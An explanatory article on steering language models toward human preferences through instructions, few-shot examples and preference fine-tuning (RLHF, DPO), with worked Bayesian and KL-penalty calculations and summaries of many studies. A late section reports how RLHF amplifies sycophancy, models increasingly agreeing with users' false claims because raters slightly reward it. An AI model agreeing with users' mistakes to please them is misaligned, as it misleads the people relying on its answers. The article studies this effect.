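# Zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for matching human preferences, and how far the match generalises

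## The methods, and how matching a preference differs from copying examples

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers and users have three main ways to steer such a model toward what people prefer. They can describe the preference in an instruction, place a few worked examples before the request, or train the model further on data from people. Only further training changes the model itself, since instructions and examples are part of its input.

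Any of these methods can produce output that looks right on the cases someone checked. How well the output matches the preference on other cases depends on whether the model learned the preference itself or some feature of the examples that correlated with it.

### Base models and post-trained models

Every assistant begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, not as a command. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, adds George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3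 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given target answers. Preference optimisation then trains the model on judgements about which of several answers is better. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and this stage doesn't use preference judgements.

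### One request, three methods

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave "zero-shot" and "few-shot" their present meaning for prompts, which is based on the number of examples in the prompt. Both terms are older, and some researchers had used "zero-shot" even for prompts full of examples, as long as the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, were unchanged.

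Suppose a user likes short answers in everyday words and wants to know why bread goes stale.

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction, such as "Answer briefly, in everyday words", and the question, but no examples. This method takes the least work, but a short instruction leaves details unspecified, such as how brief the answer should be and whether "starch" is an everyday word. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, where even a human reader has to guess which columns to include.

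With a few-shot prompt, the user pastes in other questions, such as why onions make people cry and why the sky is blue, each with an answer of the kind the user likes. The bread question comes last, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights don't change, so the effect ends when the examples are removed. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. Lambert says model testing usually uses three to eight examples, or more. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from such examples or only recognises one from its training.

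To fine-tune a model to give short, plain answers, a developer collects many questions with such answers, or many pairs of answers with the better one marked, and trains the model on them until it is more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. In 2020, fine-tuning typically used thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. This training should make the model answer briefly and plainly in every later conversation, without instructions or examples in the prompt, even when the user would have liked more detail. Developers with modest budgets often use LoRA, which trains small added matrices rather than every weight in the model.

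In practice people combine these methods. Someone who types a plain instruction into a commercial assistant is giving a zero-shot prompt to a model that has already been extensively fine-tuned. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a model on dozens of datasets phrased as instructions so that it would follow zero-shot prompts for other tasks. Any comparison of prompting with fine-tuning therefore has to state which model received the prompt.

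### What people supply

Human data comes in three main kinds. A demonstration is an example of a good answer, written by a person. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers a person prefers. A survey choice records which of a fixed set of options a person picks, such as a response to an opinion question or one of two products at stated prices.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, describes using both demonstrations and comparisons. Hired labellers wrote answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and they also ranked several outputs for the same prompt. Comparisons are attractive because most people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

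Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labellers often rate the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred for training. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a comparison dataset by four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, a source for each of the two answers, and a verdict. Developers choose the prompts and sources and people contribute only the verdict, so they can't judge short answers full of jargon, for example, if neither source ever writes one.

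Lambert reports that answers generated by stronger models have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, but that comparisons come from both models and people, and leading laboratories still value human judgments highly. When a model judges the comparisons, fine-tuning can match human preferences only as far as that model agrees with people.

### Pleasing people and predicting them

An assistant should give answers that people like, but a model that stands in for survey respondents or shoppers should predict what they will choose, whether or not anyone approves. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, connect this difference to the social sciences' old distinction between how people ought to act and how they do. Evaluators approve of cooperative and fair replies, but people playing for money also bluff and retaliate.

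Giving the answers people prefer and predicting their preferences can require different behaviour, even when nobody misbehaves. Suppose that 60 of 100 users prefer a short answer to the bread question and 40 prefer a long one. An assistant that always gives the short answer will beat a rival that always gives the long one in 60 per cent of comparisons. If it instead gives the short answer 60 per cent of the time, in proportion to users' tastes, its score against the same rival falls to 56 per cent, counting identical answers as half a win. A predictor, however, needs to match the proportions, because a forecast that everyone will choose the short answer is wrong about 40 people.

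The usual measure for an assistant is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to another system's. Zhang and Ranganath write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \text{rival}}\; P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y' \mid x)$$

The win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to the rival's over many sampled prompts *x*. It depends on the prompts, the rival and the judge as much as on the model, so 70 per cent against a weak rival may be a worse result than 45 per cent against a strong one.

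Accuracy on held-out comparisons is easier to measure. Researchers keep some of the judged pairs out of training and count how often the model ranks the answers as the person did; random guessing would score 50 per cent. They mostly use this test on reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score how much people would like an answer. Zhang and Ranganath object to using it on models that write answers, because the held-out pairs may consist of text that the model being tested would rarely produce. A model could rank those answers well and still write poor ones.

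For survey choices researchers compare two distributions: the shares of people who picked each option and the probabilities that the model assigns to them. One common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

where *P* holds the human shares and *Q* the model's probabilities. It is zero only when they are identical. If people split 60 to 40, a model that assigns 55 and 45 per cent is at a distance of about 0.005, and a model that assigns 90 and 10 is at about 0.31. Both name the more popular option correctly, so a test that looked only at the top answer would rate them equal.

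Shapira and colleagues take the probability a model gives each decision word, such as "accept" or "reject", as the next token, and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. The rescaled figures mean little if the model gave most of its probability to other words, so they exclude models that put less than 80 per cent of their probability, on average, on the decision words. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) similarly leaves base models' picks among numbered options out of its analysis, because those models had not been trained to answer by number and a pick could reflect the layout of the question more than its content.

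### Short, or plain?

Suppose a user compares two answers, A and B, to each of three questions and prefers A every time. A is always shorter than B, and B is always full of jargon while A has none. Both "this user prefers short answers" and "this user prefers plain words" fit all three choices.

Many scoring rules fit all three comparisons. If an answer gets *a* points for being the shorter of the pair and *b* points for being the plainer, answer A scores *a* + *b* and answer B scores zero, so any rule with *a* + *b* above zero gets every comparison right. These rules include (2, 0), which rewards only brevity, (0, 2), which rewards only plainness, and (3, −1), which suits someone who mildly likes jargon but strongly dislikes length. A thousand more pairs in which the preferred answer is both shorter and plainer would not narrow the choice. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022)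 says that more examples identify the right feature "provided the features are sufficiently decorrelated", meaning that they do not always appear together.

In a fourth pair, one answer to the bread question reads, in full, "Amylopectin retrogradation." The other reads: "Baking softens the starch in the dough. Over the next few days the starch slowly stiffens again, and the bread turns firm and dry." The short answer scores *a* and the plain one scores *b*, so the user's choice shows which score is larger.

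Suppose the user picks the longer, plain answer. A model that also picks it shows preference match, which means agreement with people's judgements on cases the model was not shown. Picking the two-word answer would be mimicry, because the model would have reproduced the brevity of the examples without the preference behind it. If the user had picked the two-word answer, the reverse would be true, so whether following a feature such as brevity counts as mimicry depends on the person's judgement of the held-out case. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the labels without capturing what the researcher wants to measure, and acknowledges that a longer story can also be a better one.

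Testing on held-out cases is not enough if those cases resemble the examples too closely. The usual practice is to collect many pairs and set aside a random tenth for testing. If the shorter text is also the plainer one in every pair, a model that has learned only to prefer shorter text gets a perfect score on that tenth. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem for robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. When a robot feeds a patient, the spoon nearly always approaches from the front of the face, so the measures "less far in front of the mouth" and "nearer to the mouth" rank almost all the recorded attempts alike. They differ only when a robot trained to maximise the first measure's score carries the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

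So the test cases must be ones where the features predict different labels. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses few-shot prompts in which positive film reviews carry one label and negative restaurant reviews carry the other. It then tests the model on cases such as positive restaurant reviews, where sentiment and topic point to opposite labels. The shares of answers that follow sentiment and topic add up to 100 per cent, and an even split means the model favours neither feature.

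*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to create pairs of answers that differ in a feature such as jargon. The model rewrites an answer with more jargon at roughly the same length, then rewrites that version back, so that both answers in the pair carry any marks that rewriting leaves. Three people judge each of 100 such pairs per feature, so the study can compare the model being tested with what people actually prefer rather than with a researcher's view of what they should prefer.

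Even in a well-built fourth pair, a model could choose the plain answer because it contains no Latinate words or because it is written in full sentences. A fifth pair might reveal that, so preference match always refers to a particular set of held-out cases.

### Four kinds of transfer

Held-out cases can differ from the examples in several ways, and claims that a model "generalises" often leave the way unstated. Four kinds of transfer matter most:

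- New prompts of the same type: other everyday science questions, from the same user, in the same form.
- New tasks or subjects: from explaining bread to summarising a contract. Wei and colleagues use a strict test here. They count a dataset as unseen only if fine-tuning included no dataset of the same task type, where some earlier work had excluded only the dataset itself.
- New people, who supplied none of the data. OpenAI asked labellers who had produced no training data to judge its models, and also trained reward models on some labellers to predict the verdicts of others. The new labellers came through the same two contracting firms as the old ones, so they were new individuals but hardly a new population.
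- New conversation formats: from a single question to a long exchange, or from a chat to a numbered survey item. A change of format can be invisible to the user. Shapira and colleagues run models both on plain text and inside a chat template, the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from another's, to keep the effect of the format apart from the effect of training.

Each kind tests a different assumption. Suppose a user prefers plain words, but the model learns to give short answers instead. It will do well on further everyday questions as long as the short answers are also the plain ones. It will often fail on questions about contract law, where the shortest answer is often a term of art such as "force majeure". A model that learned to use plain words will do well on both sets of questions, but it won't satisfy a lawyer who wants the term of art. It learned the first user's preference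 correctly, and more data from that user wouldn't reveal the lawyer's.

Success with new people does not carry over to new subjects either. A hundred new judges may all approve of the model's answers about bread, but if those answers are both short and plain, their approval doesn't show whether they liked the brevity or the plain wording. Preferences may also depend on the format. Someone who likes a brief first reply may want a fuller one after asking "why?", and comparisons of single answers to single questions provide no evidence about that.

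## What instructions and examples in the prompt do

A base model given only the question "Why does bread go stale?" could continue it in many ways. The question might come from a forum, where a reply would follow, or from a list of quiz questions, where another question would. The model assigns some probability to each continuation. Because the model's weights stay fixed, an instruction or example placed before the question can only change how likely each continuation is.

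Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described this shift as a kind of statistical updating. A model trained on long, coherent documents learns to work out what sort of document it is in, since that helps it predict the rest. It treats a few-shot prompt in the same way and infers the hidden "concept" that the examples share. In symbols,

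$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

where *c* is a concept such as "this user likes short answers". The output is an average over concepts, each weighted by how probable it is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues supported the theory with small models trained on artificial data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use.

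### Short or plain, in numbers

Take again the user who three times chose an answer that was both shorter and plainer than the alternative. Suppose a model considers two rules, "this user picks the shorter answer" and "this user picks the plainer answer", and expects the user to follow the true rule nine times in ten. Suppose also that it starts with 80 per cent of its belief on the first rule and 20 per cent on the second. These figures are invented, but any others would work in the same way. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a set of choices:

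$$\frac{P(\text{short} \mid \text{choices})}{P(\text{plain} \mid \text{choices})} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{plain})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{short})}{P(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{plain})}$$

Both rules give each of the three choices a probability of 0.9, so every factor in the product is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of "short", however many such pairs the model sees. The pairs could still be evidence against a different hypothesis. If the model had also considered that the user picks at random, the three choices would have lowered the odds of that hypothesis against either rule by a factor of almost six.

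Now the user picks a longer, plain answer over a two-word technical one. This choice had a probability of 0.1 under the "short" rule and 0.9 under the "plain" rule, so the odds of "short" to "plain" change from 4:1 to 4:9, and the probability of "plain" rises to 69 per cent. A second such choice raises it to 95 per cent. If the starting odds had been 99:1 for "short", "plain" would have become the more probable rule only after three such choices.

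An instruction is one more piece of evidence in the calculation. If users who care about plain words are twenty times as likely to write "use everyday words" as users who care only about length, that instruction changes the odds from 4 to 1 for "short" to 5 to 1 for "plain", without any examples.

Real models follow this formula only loosely. In the formula, the order of the examples makes no difference, and enough consistent evidence overcomes any starting belief short of certainty. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models relied more on examples close to the final question, and that associations from pretraining persisted whatever the examples showed. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which a prompt pushes a model better than it predicts how far the model moves.

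### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Examples might help by showing the model which familiar task to perform, such as judging whether a review is positive. The model might also learn a new rule from them, such as labelling complaints "bar" and compliments "foo".

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each run in two ways, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models generally still did better than with no examples.

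Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from texts. When the examples no longer paired texts with labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples had mostly shown what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer.

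It is easy to read too much into this result, because the averages hide a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a financial news dataset, and the study did not cover open-ended writing. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model uses labels at all. In a two-way task, about half of them agree with the familiar rule and half with its opposite, so the evidence roughly cancels and even a perfect Bayesian would keep its starting belief.

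Consistently reversed labels are a harder test, because every example supports the reversed rule. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes such an experiment with 16 examples per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with correct labels. When every label was reversed, its score against the true answers fell to 22.5 per cent, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Smaller models barely changed their answers. Fine-tuning on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo", but also more likely to rely on the ordinary meanings of words. With reversed labels, the fine-tuned versions never fell below chance, while a base version fell as low as 31 per cent.

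Newer small models have the same difficulty. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight labelled film reviews. It scored 92.5 per cent with correct labels and 47.4 per cent with reversed ones, so in the reversed case it reliably followed neither the usual meanings nor the new ones. When *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a navigation puzzle, prompting alone performed poorly and fine-tuning did much better. If preferences behave like labels, examples will work better for a user with common tastes than for one with unusual tastes, such as a liking for jargon.

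In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three base models of three to four billion parameters learn a new rule from a dozen labelled sentences. In the model they studied most closely, about twenty attention heads (components that move information between tokens) attach the class of each sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the label that follows it. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety later heads find the labels attached to sentences of the same class and copy them forward. Two dozen more heads counteract the model's tendency to favour the most recent label, which appears when they are removed.

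Gao and Gao then used ordinary words as labels and measured how strongly the models favoured the right one. Part of that preference came from the examples and part from the words' meanings. Each part alone gave odds of between 9 and 18 to 1. The two parts add on a logarithmic scale, as starting belief and evidence do in Bayes' rule, so they nearly cancel when the labels are reversed. That would explain scores close to chance. So these models use both recognition and learning, at least for labelling sentences. In the one post-trained model they examined, both parts were about two and a half times as large, and their ratio was unchanged.

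### Describing a preference and showing it

A written instruction can name the feature that matters. If the preferred answers in a set of examples are both plainer and shorter, the examples don't show which feature matters, but the instruction "Use everyday words, even if the answer gets longer" does. An instruction can also state an exception, such as using the exact term in legal questions, which examples could convey only if some of them were about law.

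Examples are better than instructions at showing amounts. Two sample answers of forty words each make clear what the user means by "briefly". Examples can also convey a tone that the user recognises but couldn't describe. Their weakness is that they show every feature of the sample answers, including ones the user never noticed.

Si and colleagues also compared several ways of resolving the ambiguity in their few-shot prompts, each of which had 16 examples that fitted two rules. They tried to steer the model toward the less usual rule, such as labelling reviews by length or punctuation instead of sentiment. The table shows how often the model followed that rule in test cases where the two rules gave different labels, averaged over features and datasets.

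| Prompt | GPT-3 base model (davinci) | Post-trained model (text-davinci-002) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| With an instruction naming the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| With label words that hint at the rule | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| With an explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| With half the examples replaced by separating ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction did not help the base model, but it helped the post-trained model slightly more than eight separating examples did. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, eight such examples would multiply the odds by about 43 million, but they brought the post-trained model only to roughly an even split.

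Some features were much harder to convey than others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, an instruction to label by genre raised the post-trained model's score by more than 40 points, but one to label by length raised it by only 7. Labelling texts by length is a different task from writing short answers, so this result does not show that a model will ignore an instruction to "be brief".

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

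Besides labelling tasks, which have one right answer, researchers have tested whether a prompt alone can make a base model reply as people expect an assistant to. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used the base version of Llama 2 13B and a store of 9,716 requests, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For every new request, a search tool found the most similar stored requests, and about nine of them went into the prompt with their answers. GPT-4 then compared the model's replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

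The base model's win rate rose from 11.4 per cent without examples to 78.4 per cent with them. Meta's post-trained version of the same size reached 84.1 per cent. Randomly chosen examples gave 62.9 per cent, so about three quarters of the gain came from seeing any answered requests. This suggests that the model mainly needed to recognise that a question calls for an answer.

The choice of examples still mattered for difficult requests. When a user asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, the base model sometimes declined politely and sometimes swore at the user. GPT-3.5 had refused the two closest requests in the store and answered the next three, and Han suspected that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

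Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced the search with one fixed prompt, URIAL. It starts with written rules for a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. Lin and colleagues rewrote the sample answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly restatement of the question, numbered points where suitable and a short summary. The answer to the torture question comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

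Lin and colleagues expected this to work because they had compared base and post-trained models token by token. At each position in the post-trained model's answers to 1,000 requests, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first in 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three in 92.2 per cent. The remaining tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", while the models agreed on most of the factual content. The differences also shrank as the answers went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant.

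These percentages measure how well a base model continues a good answer that has already begun. When the model has to start the answer itself, it may repeat the question or invent more questions. The percentages also give every token equal weight, although a single "sorry" at the start can turn an answer into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT score them for safety. For Llama 2 7B, the average score was 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with ordinary examples, 3.72 with retrieved ones and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.47 for the post-trained version. With stronger base models, URIAL scored slightly higher than post-training, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B. Lin and colleagues still expected fine-tuning to remain necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

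Moving from ordinary examples to URIAL changed several things at once. The prompt gained written rules and a sample refusal, the average answer grew from 87 to 200 words, and the safety score rose from 1.97 to 4.29. The scores don't show which of these mattered most. They also reflect the judges' tastes, and a user who wants short answers might well have preferred the 87-word version. In a separate check, however, human comparisons agreed with GPT's 87.8 per cent of the time.

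If post-training changes the start of an answer most, examples may be needed only there. *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model's token probabilities with and without examples in the prompt. The examples changed the probabilities a lot at the tokens that separate the question from the answer and at the first few tokens of the answer, but little after that. In Bayesian terms, the answer's opening words are by then evidence of what kind of text this is.

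In their method, the model writes the first ten tokens with the examples in the prompt, then continues without them. The method also saves the model's internal state at the separating tokens and reuses it for the rest of the answer. With Mistral 7B, the win rate against GPT-4 was 22.6 per cent without examples, 40.4 per cent with ordinary few-shot prompting and 44.3 per cent with the new method, which ran almost five times as fast as few-shot prompting. Mistral's own fine-tuned version scored 43.3 per cent. GPT-4 was also the judge, but computer science students compared the new method with the fine-tuned version on a sample of prompts. They preferred the new method in 35.4 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned version in 24.1 per cent, and the rest were ties.

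The method did badly when a request called for a list, where each new item starts afresh. The examples again made a large difference on these requests. The method also did little for safety in the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, which scored 2.09 out of 5, compared with 5.00 for Meta's post-trained version.

### Turning comparisons into a written instruction

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) converts pairwise comparisons into an instruction. A language model reads 20 preference pairs and proposes rules that would explain why each preferred answer won. The procedure then merges similar rules, checks them on held-out pairs and ranks those that remain. Finally, a model combines the best rules into a specification of 150 to 300 words, which goes at the start of every prompt.

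The examples are still ambiguous, because if the shorter answer were also the plainer one in every pair, the model could write down either rule. But the guess is now in writing, where a user can check it. One specification, compiled from a dataset of general requests, included the rule "Provide specific food recommendations that align with the request and avoid non-food items." The model had apparently turned a few pairs about food into a rule for every conversation, but a reader can spot this mimicry and delete the rule.

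Krishnan and colleagues tested specifications on seven datasets, covering subjects from mathematics and computer code to psychotherapy. They compared the post-trained model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, unchanged, with a version given the specification and a version fine-tuned on about 1,000 pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO, explained in the next section). The specification beat DPO on every dataset, with an average win rate of 75 per cent. But the two did about equally well against the unchanged model, with win rates of 70 per cent for the specification and 71 per cent for DPO.

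Those results look inconsistent, and one possible reason is that language models did all the judging. For 13 to 25 per cent of prompts, the three verdicts were circular, with each version beating one rival and losing to the other. On small samples with known human or dataset labels, the main judge agreed with the label in only 60 to 75 per cent of cases. Krishnan and colleagues also reported the best of three rule-writing models for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, though this made little difference to the averages.

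The wording of a specification mattered as well as its content. In preliminary tests on five datasets, specifications written as a flowing description of an expert won 70 per cent of comparisons with DPO, while numbered lists of the same rules won 47 per cent.

The method failed most clearly on HH-Helpful, a dataset of general requests to an assistant. With the specification, the model won only 55 per cent of comparisons with its unchanged version, which is hard to distinguish from chance, while with DPO it won 70 per cent. A paragraph of rules can cover preferences about correct code or honest answers, but apparently not what people want from an assistant across arbitrary requests. Fine-tuning can pick up some of those preferences without anyone having to state them.

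## What fine-tuning on preferences does

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to lower a number called the loss. When people disagree, what the model learns from them depends on the loss. Some losses train it to give each answer about as often as people favour it, while others train it to give the most popular answer nearly every time.

In the formulas below, *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

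### Copying given answers

SFT needs a target answer *y*\* for each prompt. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over the training examples. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give every target, and it grows as the targets become less likely. If each prompt has a single target, the lowest loss belongs to a model that always gives it, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out.

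Suppose that people wrote 60 short answers and 40 long ones to the question of why bread goes stale. For simplicity, we can treat all the short answers as one answer, A, and all the long ones as another, B. If the model gives A with probability *p*, the loss is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. A model that gave A 98 per cent of the time would have more than twice the minimum loss. SFT therefore tends to reproduce the proportions in its data. The same happens if a developer runs SFT on the winners of comparisons, because if 60 per cent of raters pick A, then A is the target in 60 per cent of the examples.

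### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference optimisation usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here A ≻ B means that a rater prefers A to B, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50 per cent probability that a rater prefers A. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap between the rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and if 90 per cent do, it is about 2.2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

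A reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the answer that the rater chose and *y_l* the one that lost. With a 60 to 40 split, this loss is lowest at a gap of 0.405. If everyone prefers A, no finite gap is best, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large scores.

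### Raising the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

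The reference model π_ref is usually the SFT model from which this training starts. The second term is the KL penalty, and a larger weight β keeps the model closer to the reference. (Some papers, including the one by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, write β for the inverse of this weight.) Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and helps preserve variety in its answers.

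If the model could take on any set of probabilities, the best one would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β D_KL(π ‖ π\*) for each prompt. Training can't change the first part, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. For two answers, *Z* cancels:

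$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Like Bayes' rule for examples in a prompt, the formula multiplies the starting odds by a factor. But here the developer chooses β, which sets the size of that factor.

### What happens to a 60 per cent preference

With a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), the factor is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the starting odds are even, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the fine-tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The table also includes two starting models with uneven odds.

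| KL penalty weight β | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 20% | A's share if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 23% | 83% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | over 99% |

Much smaller majorities can have the same effect. If only 51 per cent of raters prefer A, a model that starts out giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 60 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 per cent at β = 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), stresses that this is the correct solution of the objective, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to the reward term. Without a penalty, a model earns the highest average reward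 by always giving the top-scoring answer, however small its lead.

The developer of an assistant may want this. Against a model that always gives B, the model trained at β = 0.1 wins 59.8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 56 per cent for a model that follows the raters' proportions. Rafailov and colleagues also give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify it, but nobody wants the model to state it as fact in half of its answers.

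Optimising for a preference is therefore a different task from predicting, which requires reproducing how preferences are distributed. The two give the same result only in particular settings, such as β = 1 with a starting model that gives every response equal probability.

Any trait that raters slightly favour gets the same treatment, including agreement with a user's mistakes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, under a strong KL penalty, a trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average. The change in its frequency is roughly

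$$\frac{1}{\beta}\; q\,(1-q)\,\Delta r$$

where *q* is how often the starting model shows the trait and Δ*r* is the difference in average reward. Suppose that every answer agreeing with a false claim scores 0.1 more than every answer correcting it. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 52 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 73 per cent at β = 0.1. One that starts at 1 per cent only reaches 2.7 per cent, even at β = 0.1, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

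A reward model can amplify preferences without further training. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. If the model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and A scores higher, the best of six answers is A 98 per cent of the time. It doesn't matter how much higher A scores, because the selection depends only on the ranking.

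### Fitting the model to comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the separate reward model. They solved the formula for π\* for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

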